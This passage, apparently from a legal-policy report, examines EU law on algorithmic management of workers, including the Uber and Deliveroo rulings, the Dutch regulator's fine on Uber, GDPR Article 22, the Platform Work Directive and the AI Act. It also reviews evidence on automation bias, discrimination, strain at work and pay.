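Uber had to defend that kind of human step before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which on 4 April 2023 ruled on three claims by ride-hailing drivers. Four Uber drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, contested the closure of their accounts. Six other UK drivers wanted to know how Uber used their data, and three UK drivers wanted the same information from its competitor Ola, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*.

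The court applied the term "automated decision-making" to the companies' systems for assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, estimating the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and closing accounts over suspected fraud. The term therefore covers much more than penalties. A single ride may be worth only €12, but a system that assigns every ride largely determines what a driver earns.

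Uber defended the account closures by arguing that people had made the decision. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which summarises the first ruling in the dispute, explains that Uber's software detected possible fraud, but two employees of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account. The lower court had accepted that defence.

The Court of Appeal disagreed, concluding that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to an account of the rulings in the AI Incident Database. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had notified the drivers, without any personal contact, that it was closing their accounts for fraud. The risk team worked from an office in Kraków and gave the drivers no chance to be heard. Uber also did not make clear what qualifications its reviewers had.

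The court treated one of the four drivers differently. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, which was enough to make genuine human involvement plausible.

For the other three files, it was enough that Uber could not show that the review had any substance. The court did not need to find that nobody had opened them. Even when two people must agree, they can easily make the same mistake if they read the same fraud alert. A driver might tell them something the alert leaves out, such as a closed road that explains a detour.

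The drivers had another reason to argue that these were Article 22 decisions. People subject to such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, but scholars disagree about whether that right extends to other automated decisions (Metikoš, 2023). The court granted most of the drivers' requests. Uber had to explain how it used personal data and profiling to set pay and prices, and Ola had to explain its fraud scores and the "earning profiles" it kept on drivers.

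Uber objected that such explanations would reveal trade secrets. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court held that secrecy could not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Uber fined 584000 in penalty payments for lack of transparency*.

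### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), later looked at a different group of Uber's decisions and found no human involvement in them. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine after the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to France's CNIL through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association. The CNIL passed the complaint to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the AP's statement. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It automatically deactivated a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or if the ratings were too low. "There was no human assessment here," the AP wrote of the years 2018 to 2022.

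The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* sets out the findings of the Dutch data protection authority (AP). Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. The AP found that these decisions breached Article 22 of the GDPR, and that Uber also breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them. It added that Uber has since stopped both violations.

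The AP calculated the fine as a share of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps fines for such breaches at 4% of turnover, here about €1.78 billion. The fine is 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The AP's summary does not divide the sum between the two breaches.

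Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but that number of drivers covers only one year out of five and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected.

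The two sides also disagree about whether Uber automated permanent deactivations. Uber says it never has, while the AP says that software sometimes permanently closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings. Even if Uber is right, it would still have to defend the temporary suspensions. It says these were usually brief, so the outcome may depend on how long a driver must be without work before the effect counts as "similarly significant". A whole weekend would probably be long enough, though twenty minutes during a quiet period might not be.

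Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October. The company is still contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million that the AP imposed in 2023 and 2024 after the same French complaint. A reduction would not be unusual. An analysis that PPC Land cites found that courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers, Sterling reports.

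### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Digital Omnibus would make automated decisions easier to justify. It would replace the right not to be subject to them with a list of conditions under which companies may take them. These conditions are essentially today's three exceptions to that right: a contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent.

The proposal's main change is that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. Tomas's agency could then no longer lose simply because a supervisor had time to look at a dozen cases. It would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and Tomas could still demand that a person intervene.

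According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. That is probably true of the Article 22 finding, since Uber could have argued that it needed to block suspected fraudsters quickly to perform its contracts. The new text would have helped Uber less against the finding that it did not inform drivers properly.

Article 22 was still unchanged in early December 2026, because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position on the omnibus.

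### Stricter rules for platforms and high-risk AI

The Platform Work Directive already goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, and the omnibus would not remove the Directive's main safeguard. Article 10(5) of the Directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Neither a contract nor the worker's consent exempts a platform from this rule. A platform could object that the rule infringes its freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter, but that objection is weak, except perhaps for emergency suspensions.

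Article 11 of the directive adds human review, in which a person with authority to change a particular decision re-examines it. It also covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform cannot refuse a review by saying that a manager made the final decision. The platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the rights of the person affected, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation where correction is impossible.

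Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning continuing supervision by people able to understand the system and intervene. They do not require a person to take each decision. Under Article 14, suppliers must design the systems so that people can interpret and override the results and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, which in management is usually the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

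| Rule | Decisions covered | When a person gets involved |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision or, under the contract and consent exceptions, on request afterwards |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restriction, suspension or termination on a digital labour platform, and equivalent harm | Before the decision |
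| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions that a platform's system took or supported | On request afterwards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of high-risk AI systems | While the system is in use |

Article 10(5) does not say how thoroughly a person must review a case. But Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough staff for oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. A court could use these requirements to reject the kind of review that Uber offered in Amsterdam.

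For most platform workers in the EU, these rules are not yet enforceable against a private platform. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December 2026. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country adopts these laws, couriers there have to rely on Article 22 if an app automatically closes their account.

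### Whether the human makes a difference

If a platform's software flags 300 driver accounts a day for closure and one employee has to approve each closure, that employee has 96 seconds per case in an eight-hour day with no breaks. That may be enough time to check whether the same customer received two refunds, but not to study a week of location data, let alone call the driver and listen to the answer.

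At 20 minutes per case, the same 300 accounts would take 100 hours, so the platform would need 12 or 13 reviewers instead of one. Having two people each spend 96 seconds on a case before approving it would double the cost without giving either of them time to investigate.

The reviewer's results may still look good. If the software is wrong in 15 of the 300 cases, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. The platform could truthfully report that a human took every decision and that nearly all were correct, even though the review helped none of the 15 drivers.

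Experiments suggest that more time would not be enough to solve the problem. *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

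Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In their experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When shown recommendations with a strong racial bias, they followed them up to about 90% of the time. These people were not professional recruiters, but the Joint Research Centre's participants had relevant experience and also did not reliably notice the problem.

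Better AI can make human reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and gave them AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. Human oversight may therefore weaken as an employer's software improves.

People also override good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. This supports the labour lawyer Adams-Prassl's doubts about a broad ban on automated decisions. But the combination tended to outperform both when people alone did better than the AI, while adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI did better.

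A reviewer is therefore most likely to help when they have information the software lacks. Participants in the three hiring experiments could not question the applicants, and Uber's reviewers in Kraków similarly did not speak to the drivers. An interview before the decision gives the reviewer new evidence, so the Amsterdam court was right to treat it as more than a formality.

The reviewer must also be free to act on that evidence. PPC Land reports that the AP's March 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. An employer could test whether they do by adding cases with known errors to the daily list. If the reviewer approves nine out of ten of them, the review does not work, even if the written procedures are sound.

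Workers' accounts suggest that reviewing automated decisions can uncover many mistakes. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for the organisation. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and neither the GDPR nor the directive applies in Texas, so it does not show how often platforms in Europe wrongly deactivate workers.

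Review on request also depends on workers knowing they can ask for it. In Dutch research that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five people did not know they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land.

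## Explaining a decision and proving discrimination

In *K.L.*, a ruling on Article 47 of the Charter, the Court of Justice recognised that workers who do not know the reasons for a decision can hardly judge whether to challenge it. Workers who suspect discrimination, which Article 21 prohibits, also need evidence of how the software treats other people.

### What employers must disclose

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The right clearly covers decisions under Article 22, but it remains uncertain whether it covers others.

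Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

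Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive requires digital labour platforms to describe their automated systems in advance, and Article 11 requires them to explain individual decisions.

| Provision | What the organisation must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The logic, significance and likely consequences of an automated decision | The person concerned | On request, normally within a month |
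| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | On request, with no fixed deadline |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | The systems in use, the decisions they affect, their main parameters and the weight of each, and the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing pay | People working through the platform | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
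| | | Applicants (only the systems used in recruitment) | Before selection starts |
| | | Workers' representatives | Before use, before such changes, and on request |
| | | Authorities | On request |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11: explanation | The facts, circumstances and reasons behind any decision that a system took or supported | The person affected | Without undue delay |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11: statement of reasons | Written reasons for serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing pay | The person affected | By the day the decision takes effect |

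Suppose a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking of applicants, reviews each CV properly and rejects someone near the bottom. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply, because a person made the decision, but the applicant could ask under Article 86 of the AI Act how much the ranking mattered. If the employer had ranked applicants with a fixed points formula, Article 86 would not help either, because such a formula is probably not AI.

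Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that the article matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

It is also unclear whether Article 86 can be used yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the pending omnibus on data, postponed the main duties for high-risk employment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But an employer could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so no employment system counts as high-risk yet.

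### What counts as an explanation: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Lawyers long debated whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question for decisions under Article 22 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

After an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. She asked how the check worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down for poor credit.

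In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the duty fulfilled even though the company disclosed nothing more. CK went back to court. An expert advised that she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated under the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the answer.

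The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the system used and how it reached the result, so that they can contest that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it had sent CK.

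The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. Tomas, the temporary warehouse worker whose score fell from 71 to 58 after he missed two shifts, could receive this answer: "You lost 6.5 points for each missed shift. With one missed shift you would have scored 64.5 and stayed above the limit of 60." If he was in hospital during one of those shifts, he would know to contest the points deducted for it.

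That answer would be harder to give for a system with hundreds of interacting factors. Several changes might each have saved Tomas's shifts, and the agency could mention only the one that makes it look best. Even an accurate answer might not show whether there was discrimination, since it describes only what would have changed the result for Tomas.

### When the employer claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. An employer's scoring formula can meet that definition, but the employer cannot decide alone that secrecy outweighs a worker's right to an explanation.

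The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and may order full or partial disclosure. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance. The Amsterdam court had already rejected Uber's trade secret defence in 2023.

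Tomas's agency might say that its formula belongs to a software supplier. A court could order the agency to disclose the deduction for missed shifts but let it withhold the weights of factors that did not affect his score. Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection. If a platform reveals that three refunds in a week trigger an alert, a dishonest courier can stop at two. The platform can still tell a suspended courier which three refunds it considers suspicious.

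Courts can also show secret evidence to a small group. EU rules for trade secret litigation require such a group to include at least one person from each side and both sides' lawyers. Article 21 of the Platform Work Directive requires member states to let courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. Member states must also give courts effective ways to protect that information.

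These powers help only people who are willing to pursue a case, and few workers would spend years doing so over a few lost shifts. CK won a final ruling in October 2019 but was still waiting for a proper explanation when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Adams-Prassl points out that discrimination law applies to a decision whether a person or software makes it. Three EU directives give effect to Article 21 at work. One covers sex, another covers racial or ethnic origin, and the third covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

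Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A recruitment tool that deducts points from women's applications discriminates directly. So does a tool that deducts points for maternity leave, even if it has no data on applicants' sex, because the CJEU treats disadvantages based on pregnancy or maternity as direct sex discrimination. An employer can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, although the rules on age are more flexible.

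Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a scheduling app might deduct points from everyone who refuses evening shifts, which would disadvantage women if they refuse more of these shifts because of childcare. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Most disputes about software are likely to involve indirect discrimination, since few employers would knowingly program software to treat women worse.

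### Who has to prove what

The worker has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. EU law divides the burden this way because the employer usually holds the evidence. In two rulings that predate management by algorithm, the CJEU explained what happens when the employer withholds it.

In *Danfoss* (109/88), a Danish manufacturer paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements based on criteria such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could see their total pay but not how much each criterion added. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court ruled in 1989 that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", a woman need only show that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of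 employees. The employer must then prove that the system does not discriminate.

A worker can use the same reasoning against software that calculates pay by a secret formula. The employer has to explain the results, so she does not have to find the faulty line of code. An employer that does not understand its own software will struggle to explain its results.

*Danfoss* is less useful to a job applicant, who rarely has figures on how the employer treated others. Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia, applied twice for a software developer job at a German company. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving reasons. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person it had hired.

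In *Meister* (C-415/10), the Court held in 2012 that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. But a court deciding whether to presume discrimination could take into account the company's refusal to disclose any information. It could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had twice declined to interview her.

Under *Meister*, an employer's silence does not by itself shift the burden of proof. The prospective employer in that case had no duty to give Meister the information it withheld. Workers today have a stronger argument if the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive entitles them to an explanation, because an employer that withholds an explanation it owes should find it harder to persuade a court that it is not concealing discrimination.

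### Testing a tool that cuts women's shifts more often

Suppose a logistics company uses a scoring tool that cuts shifts for 120 of its 600 male workers (20%) and 140 of its 400 female workers (35%). Women make up 40% of the workforce but 54% of those who lose shifts. If the tool cut women's shifts at the same rate as men's, only 80 women would lose shifts.

A court would first ask whether the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 workers, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million. In a depot with 30 men and 20 women, the same percentages would mean six men and seven women, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

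The gap must also be large enough to amount to a "particular disadvantage", for which EU law sets no fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (C-167/97), the CJEU considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court doubted that this gap was enough alone, but accepted that a smaller gap might count if it persisted for a long time. A majority of the House of Lords later found that the gap in this case did count, but the government won because it justified the rule.

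The result of applying a fixed threshold would also depend on whether one counts the workers who keep their shifts or those who lose them. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate suggests discrimination. At the logistics company, 65% of women and 80% of men keep their shifts, so the women's rate is 81% of the men's, just above the threshold. But 35% of women and 20% of men lose shifts, which makes women 1.75 times as likely to lose them, and an EU court can consider both comparisons.

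The company might reply that the tool does not use workers' sex, and that part-time work explains the gap:

| | Men | Men losing shifts | Women | Women losing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 450 | 45 (10%) | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| Part-time | 150 | 75 (50%) | 250 | 125 (50%) |
| Total | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |

The tool treats men and women in the same category identically, which helps the company against a claim of direct discrimination. But this also strengthens the claim of indirect discrimination, because it shows that the category is the neutral factor that disadvantages women. The CJEU has accepted since the 1980s that worse treatment of part-time workers can discriminate against women in this way.

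The company now has to justify treating part-time workers worse. It might say that it needs reliable staff, which is a legitimate aim, and that the tool therefore deducts points for every refused shift. The court should ask for evidence that people who refuse shifts are also more likely to miss the ones they accept. If they are not, deducting points for refusals does not serve that aim.

Even if they are, a less harmful rule may work as well. Part-time workers may refuse more shifts because the app offers them shifts outside their agreed hours. The company could leave those refusals out of its score. If the corrected score predicted missed shifts just as well and cut only 22% of women's shifts, the original rule would not be necessary.

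A woman who lost shifts may struggle to get the figures she needs to begin such a case, because Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to her own data but not her colleagues'. If the company were a digital labour platform, it would have to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions every two years, including on equal treatment. Under Article 10 of the directive, workers can ask for the results, and a platform that finds a high risk of discrimination must take steps to prevent it, if appropriate by changing the system or stopping its use. Other workers may have to collect figures through a union, as in *Danfoss*.

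Figures on ethnic origin or disability may not exist, because the GDPR restricts the collection of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI extended the legal basis for certain processing to detect bias. This makes testing easier for companies that want to do it, but it does not entitle workers to see the results.

### The Bologna ruling on Deliveroo

Three Italian unions won a discrimination case against the food delivery company Deliveroo without statistics on who had lost work and without seeing its algorithm. In its *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020, the labour court of the Tribunale di Bologna examined the company's shift-booking system.

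Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the following week's calendar to the top 15% of riders at 11 a.m., to the next 25% at 3 p.m. and to everyone else at 5 p.m. Riders in the last group could book only what was left. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours when he was in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the last.

Two scores determined a rider's group. The reliability score fell if a rider booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The participation score depended on how often the rider was available from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery area they had booked.

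Deliveroo said riders could cancel until a session began without affecting their scores. But it warned on its website that cancelling less than 24 hours ahead could lower them, because that day would still count towards the 14 days used in the calculation. The rider who testified said late cancellations had reduced his reliability score from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo's witness first denied any effect on reliability, then conceded that participation could fall.

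The court found that late cancellation could lower a rider's scores, or at least the one for participation. Deliveroo had never explained exactly how it calculated the scores, although it was best placed to do so. The court therefore relied on the company's contract, its website and the witnesses.

Deliveroo's system penalised riders who missed a session to strike in the same way as those who had no good reason. The company suggested that strikers could log in and refuse every order, but they would have had to travel to the delivery area, in effect reporting for work. If they cancelled a day ahead, the company could replace them and the strike would lose its force. Riders who were ill or caring for a sick child usually could not leave home to log in.

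Deliveroo described its system as unaware of riders' reasons. The court replied that this made the system discriminatory, because it treated different situations alike. The company could also correct scores when it wanted to, and had done so after an accident prevented a rider from working consecutive shifts and after its website failed. The court therefore considered ignoring every other reason a deliberate choice.

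After finding indirect discrimination, the court asked Deliveroo to justify the system. The company asserted that its aim was legitimate and its means appropriate because the riders were self-employed, but it offered no concrete evidence that it needed to ignore strikes and illness. The fact that booking was optional did not help the company's case, because riders without a booking could log in only if places remained.

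Italian law let the unions sue on behalf of a group whose members could not be directly identified, so they did not have to name any rider who had lost work. Potential disadvantage was enough. These rules made the case easier to bring but left the actual harm unmeasured.

The court's treatment of strikes is also open to challenge. It classed union activity as a "belief" under the Italian law that implements the EU's equality directive. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) defends that reading against Italian scholars who dispute it. But in 2022 the CJEU held in C-344/20 that the directive does not cover trade union beliefs. Member states may still protect union members through their own laws, but courts elsewhere in the EU could not rely on the directive to follow the Bologna court on strikes.

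The directive covers disability. The CJEU treats a long-term illness as a disability if it hinders a person's full participation in working life, so a rider with a chronic condition could use the Bologna reasoning under EU law. A rider who misses one Friday evening because of a short illness such as flu would need to rely on another rule.

Deliveroo had scrapped the ranking on 2 November 2020 and asked the court to end the case. The court refused, because the unions also wanted a finding of discrimination and damages. It could no longer order Deliveroo to change the system, but it did order the company to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*.

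The court also awarded the unions €50,000 for non-financial harm, citing the system's nationwide, systematic and public use. EU law requires penalties for discrimination to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and Purificato notes that the award was meant to deter and punish as well as compensate. The riders received nothing under the order. Any rider who wanted compensation for lost shifts would have had to bring a separate claim and prove how much less they had worked because of the ranking.

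## Pay, pace of work and health

Article 31 of the Charter, on fair and just working conditions, is the main provision for harm that affects all workers equally, such as exhaustion. Discrimination law would not have helped Deliveroo's riders in Bologna if the booking system had exhausted them all to the same degree.

### What Article 31 protects

Article 31(1) protects health, safety and dignity at work, while Article 31(2) covers maximum working hours, daily and weekly rest, and paid annual leave. Of these rights, the CJEU has so far confirmed direct effect against private employers only for paid annual leave.

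According to the official explanations to the Charter, "dignity" comes from a provision of the revised European Social Charter on sexual harassment and bullying. An employer could therefore argue that the word was not meant to cover a fast conveyor belt or a demanding target. That argument does not affect the right to healthy and safe working conditions, which is usually the stronger basis for a complaint about pace.

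The Charter contains no general right to fair pay. Article 31 covers low pay only indirectly, when the way an employer sets pay pushes people to work too fast or too long.

### How software changes pace, hours and pay

Targets can rise without anyone deciding to raise them. Suppose a warehouse sets each month's target at the previous month's average. Three pickers handle 90, 100 and 110 items an hour, so the first target is 100. The slowest picker speeds up to meet it, the others keep their pace, and the average rises to 103. After several months the target approaches 110, the speed of the fastest picker.

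An idle-time alert, like the one in Amazon's French warehouses, can affect people who never set it off. If the alert comes after ten minutes without a scan and the toilet is four minutes' walk away, a picker may decide not to go. France's Council of State defended Amazon's indicators partly because they rarely went off, but the rarity of alerts is weak evidence that the indicators did no harm.

Scheduling software can cut staff costs by publishing shifts late, when demand forecasts are more accurate. Workers then have less time to arrange childcare or a second job. *Job Quality and Digitalisation* reports that workers describe the resulting mixture of paid and unpaid periods as "atomised" and "punctuated" time.

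Software can also set a new price for every job. A courier who is offered €4.20 for one delivery and €5.60 for a similar one an hour later cannot tell whether to keep waiting or go home. Workers may also fear refusing a job. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in Human Rights Watch's research in a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

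### Evidence on strain and exhaustion

In Eurofound's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, employees who said that software monitored them, allocated their tasks or set their hours reported heavier demands of almost every kind, especially workload and time pressure. They were also more likely to have job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed resources such as autonomy and support.

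Of the three functions, monitoring had the most consistent link to poor health and well-being. Employees who had both strained jobs and automated monitoring reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the two factors separately would predict, although the extra effect was small. Automated task allocation had no such extra effect. Automated scheduling slightly reduced the effects of strain, perhaps because some of these systems make hours more regular, but this effect was only marginally significant.

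Respondents answered the survey only once, so these correlations cannot show whether the monitoring or the strain came first. Employers may buy monitoring software mainly for jobs that were already hard, such as call-centre work, and exhausted workers may be more aware of being watched.

A second, larger survey produced similar results. The Joint Research Centre questioned more than 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Using these data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) link algorithmic management to less autonomy, more stress and less freedom to take breaks. The links to lost discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed how people did a task and how fast. Workers subject to several algorithmic management practices at once tended to report worse conditions.

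However, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the same survey, finds the negative associations almost exclusively in central and eastern member states. Results in western countries were generally neutral. The paper attributes the difference to labour market institutions. The results do not prove this, because countries also differ in the kinds of jobs they have, but they are evidence that the software does not do the same damage everywhere.

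According to the Joint Research Centre, case studies of algorithmic management in logistics and health care in Italy, France, India and South Africa found simpler work processes and efficiency gains, but also risks to job quality and a risk of intrusive surveillance.

### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Injury records avoid some of the problems of asking people how they feel. Greenwood, Burtch and Ravindran compared annual injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains that led to lighter duties (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025).

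The total number of injuries would fall only if severe injuries had been almost twice as common as non-severe ones. A warehouse that started with 40 injuries of each kind a year would go from 80 to about 95.

The researchers also found that sprains and strains rose more in robotic warehouses than in others during busy periods such as Prime Day. The robots were there all year, so this suggests that the faster pace caused some of the injuries. In online posts, workers at robotic sites called the job less physically exhausting, but some reported having to pick items two or three times as fast as colleagues elsewhere. The study measures the combined effect of robots and the targets that came with them, so it does not show what the same targets would do in a warehouse without robots.

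Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries overall and of lost-time injuries. Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* reports that, in company records obtained by the news organisation Reveal, serious injuries were more common at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. The findings conflict partly because Reveal counted injuries that led to restricted duties as serious, while the 141-warehouse study classed them as non-severe. Outside warehousing, Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, cites research that links robots to lower injury rates, particularly in manufacturing.

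### Uber's variable pay in the UK

The most detailed study of pay set by software covers drivers in the UK, where the Charter no longer applies. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips that 258 Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used data protection law to obtain their records from Uber.

Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London and then extended it to the rest of the UK. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors such as location, time and the chance of a cancellation.

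| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, only from accepting a job to drop-off | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work but by only 3% if it does not, so most of the drop came from longer unpaid waits. Drivers bear this loss because Uber can keep more of them available without paying them to wait.

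Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, which supports its statement that its cut was stable. But it took more than half on some trips and lost money on others, and its share tended to be larger on expensive trips.

Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips. Models trained on trips under the new system did well, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns if Uber leaves them unchanged for long enough.

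Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. Their volunteers may also have had more problems with Uber than other drivers did. The uneven split of fares, however, follows directly from the new system. It is still unknown whether the software would offer two drivers different pay for an identical trip.

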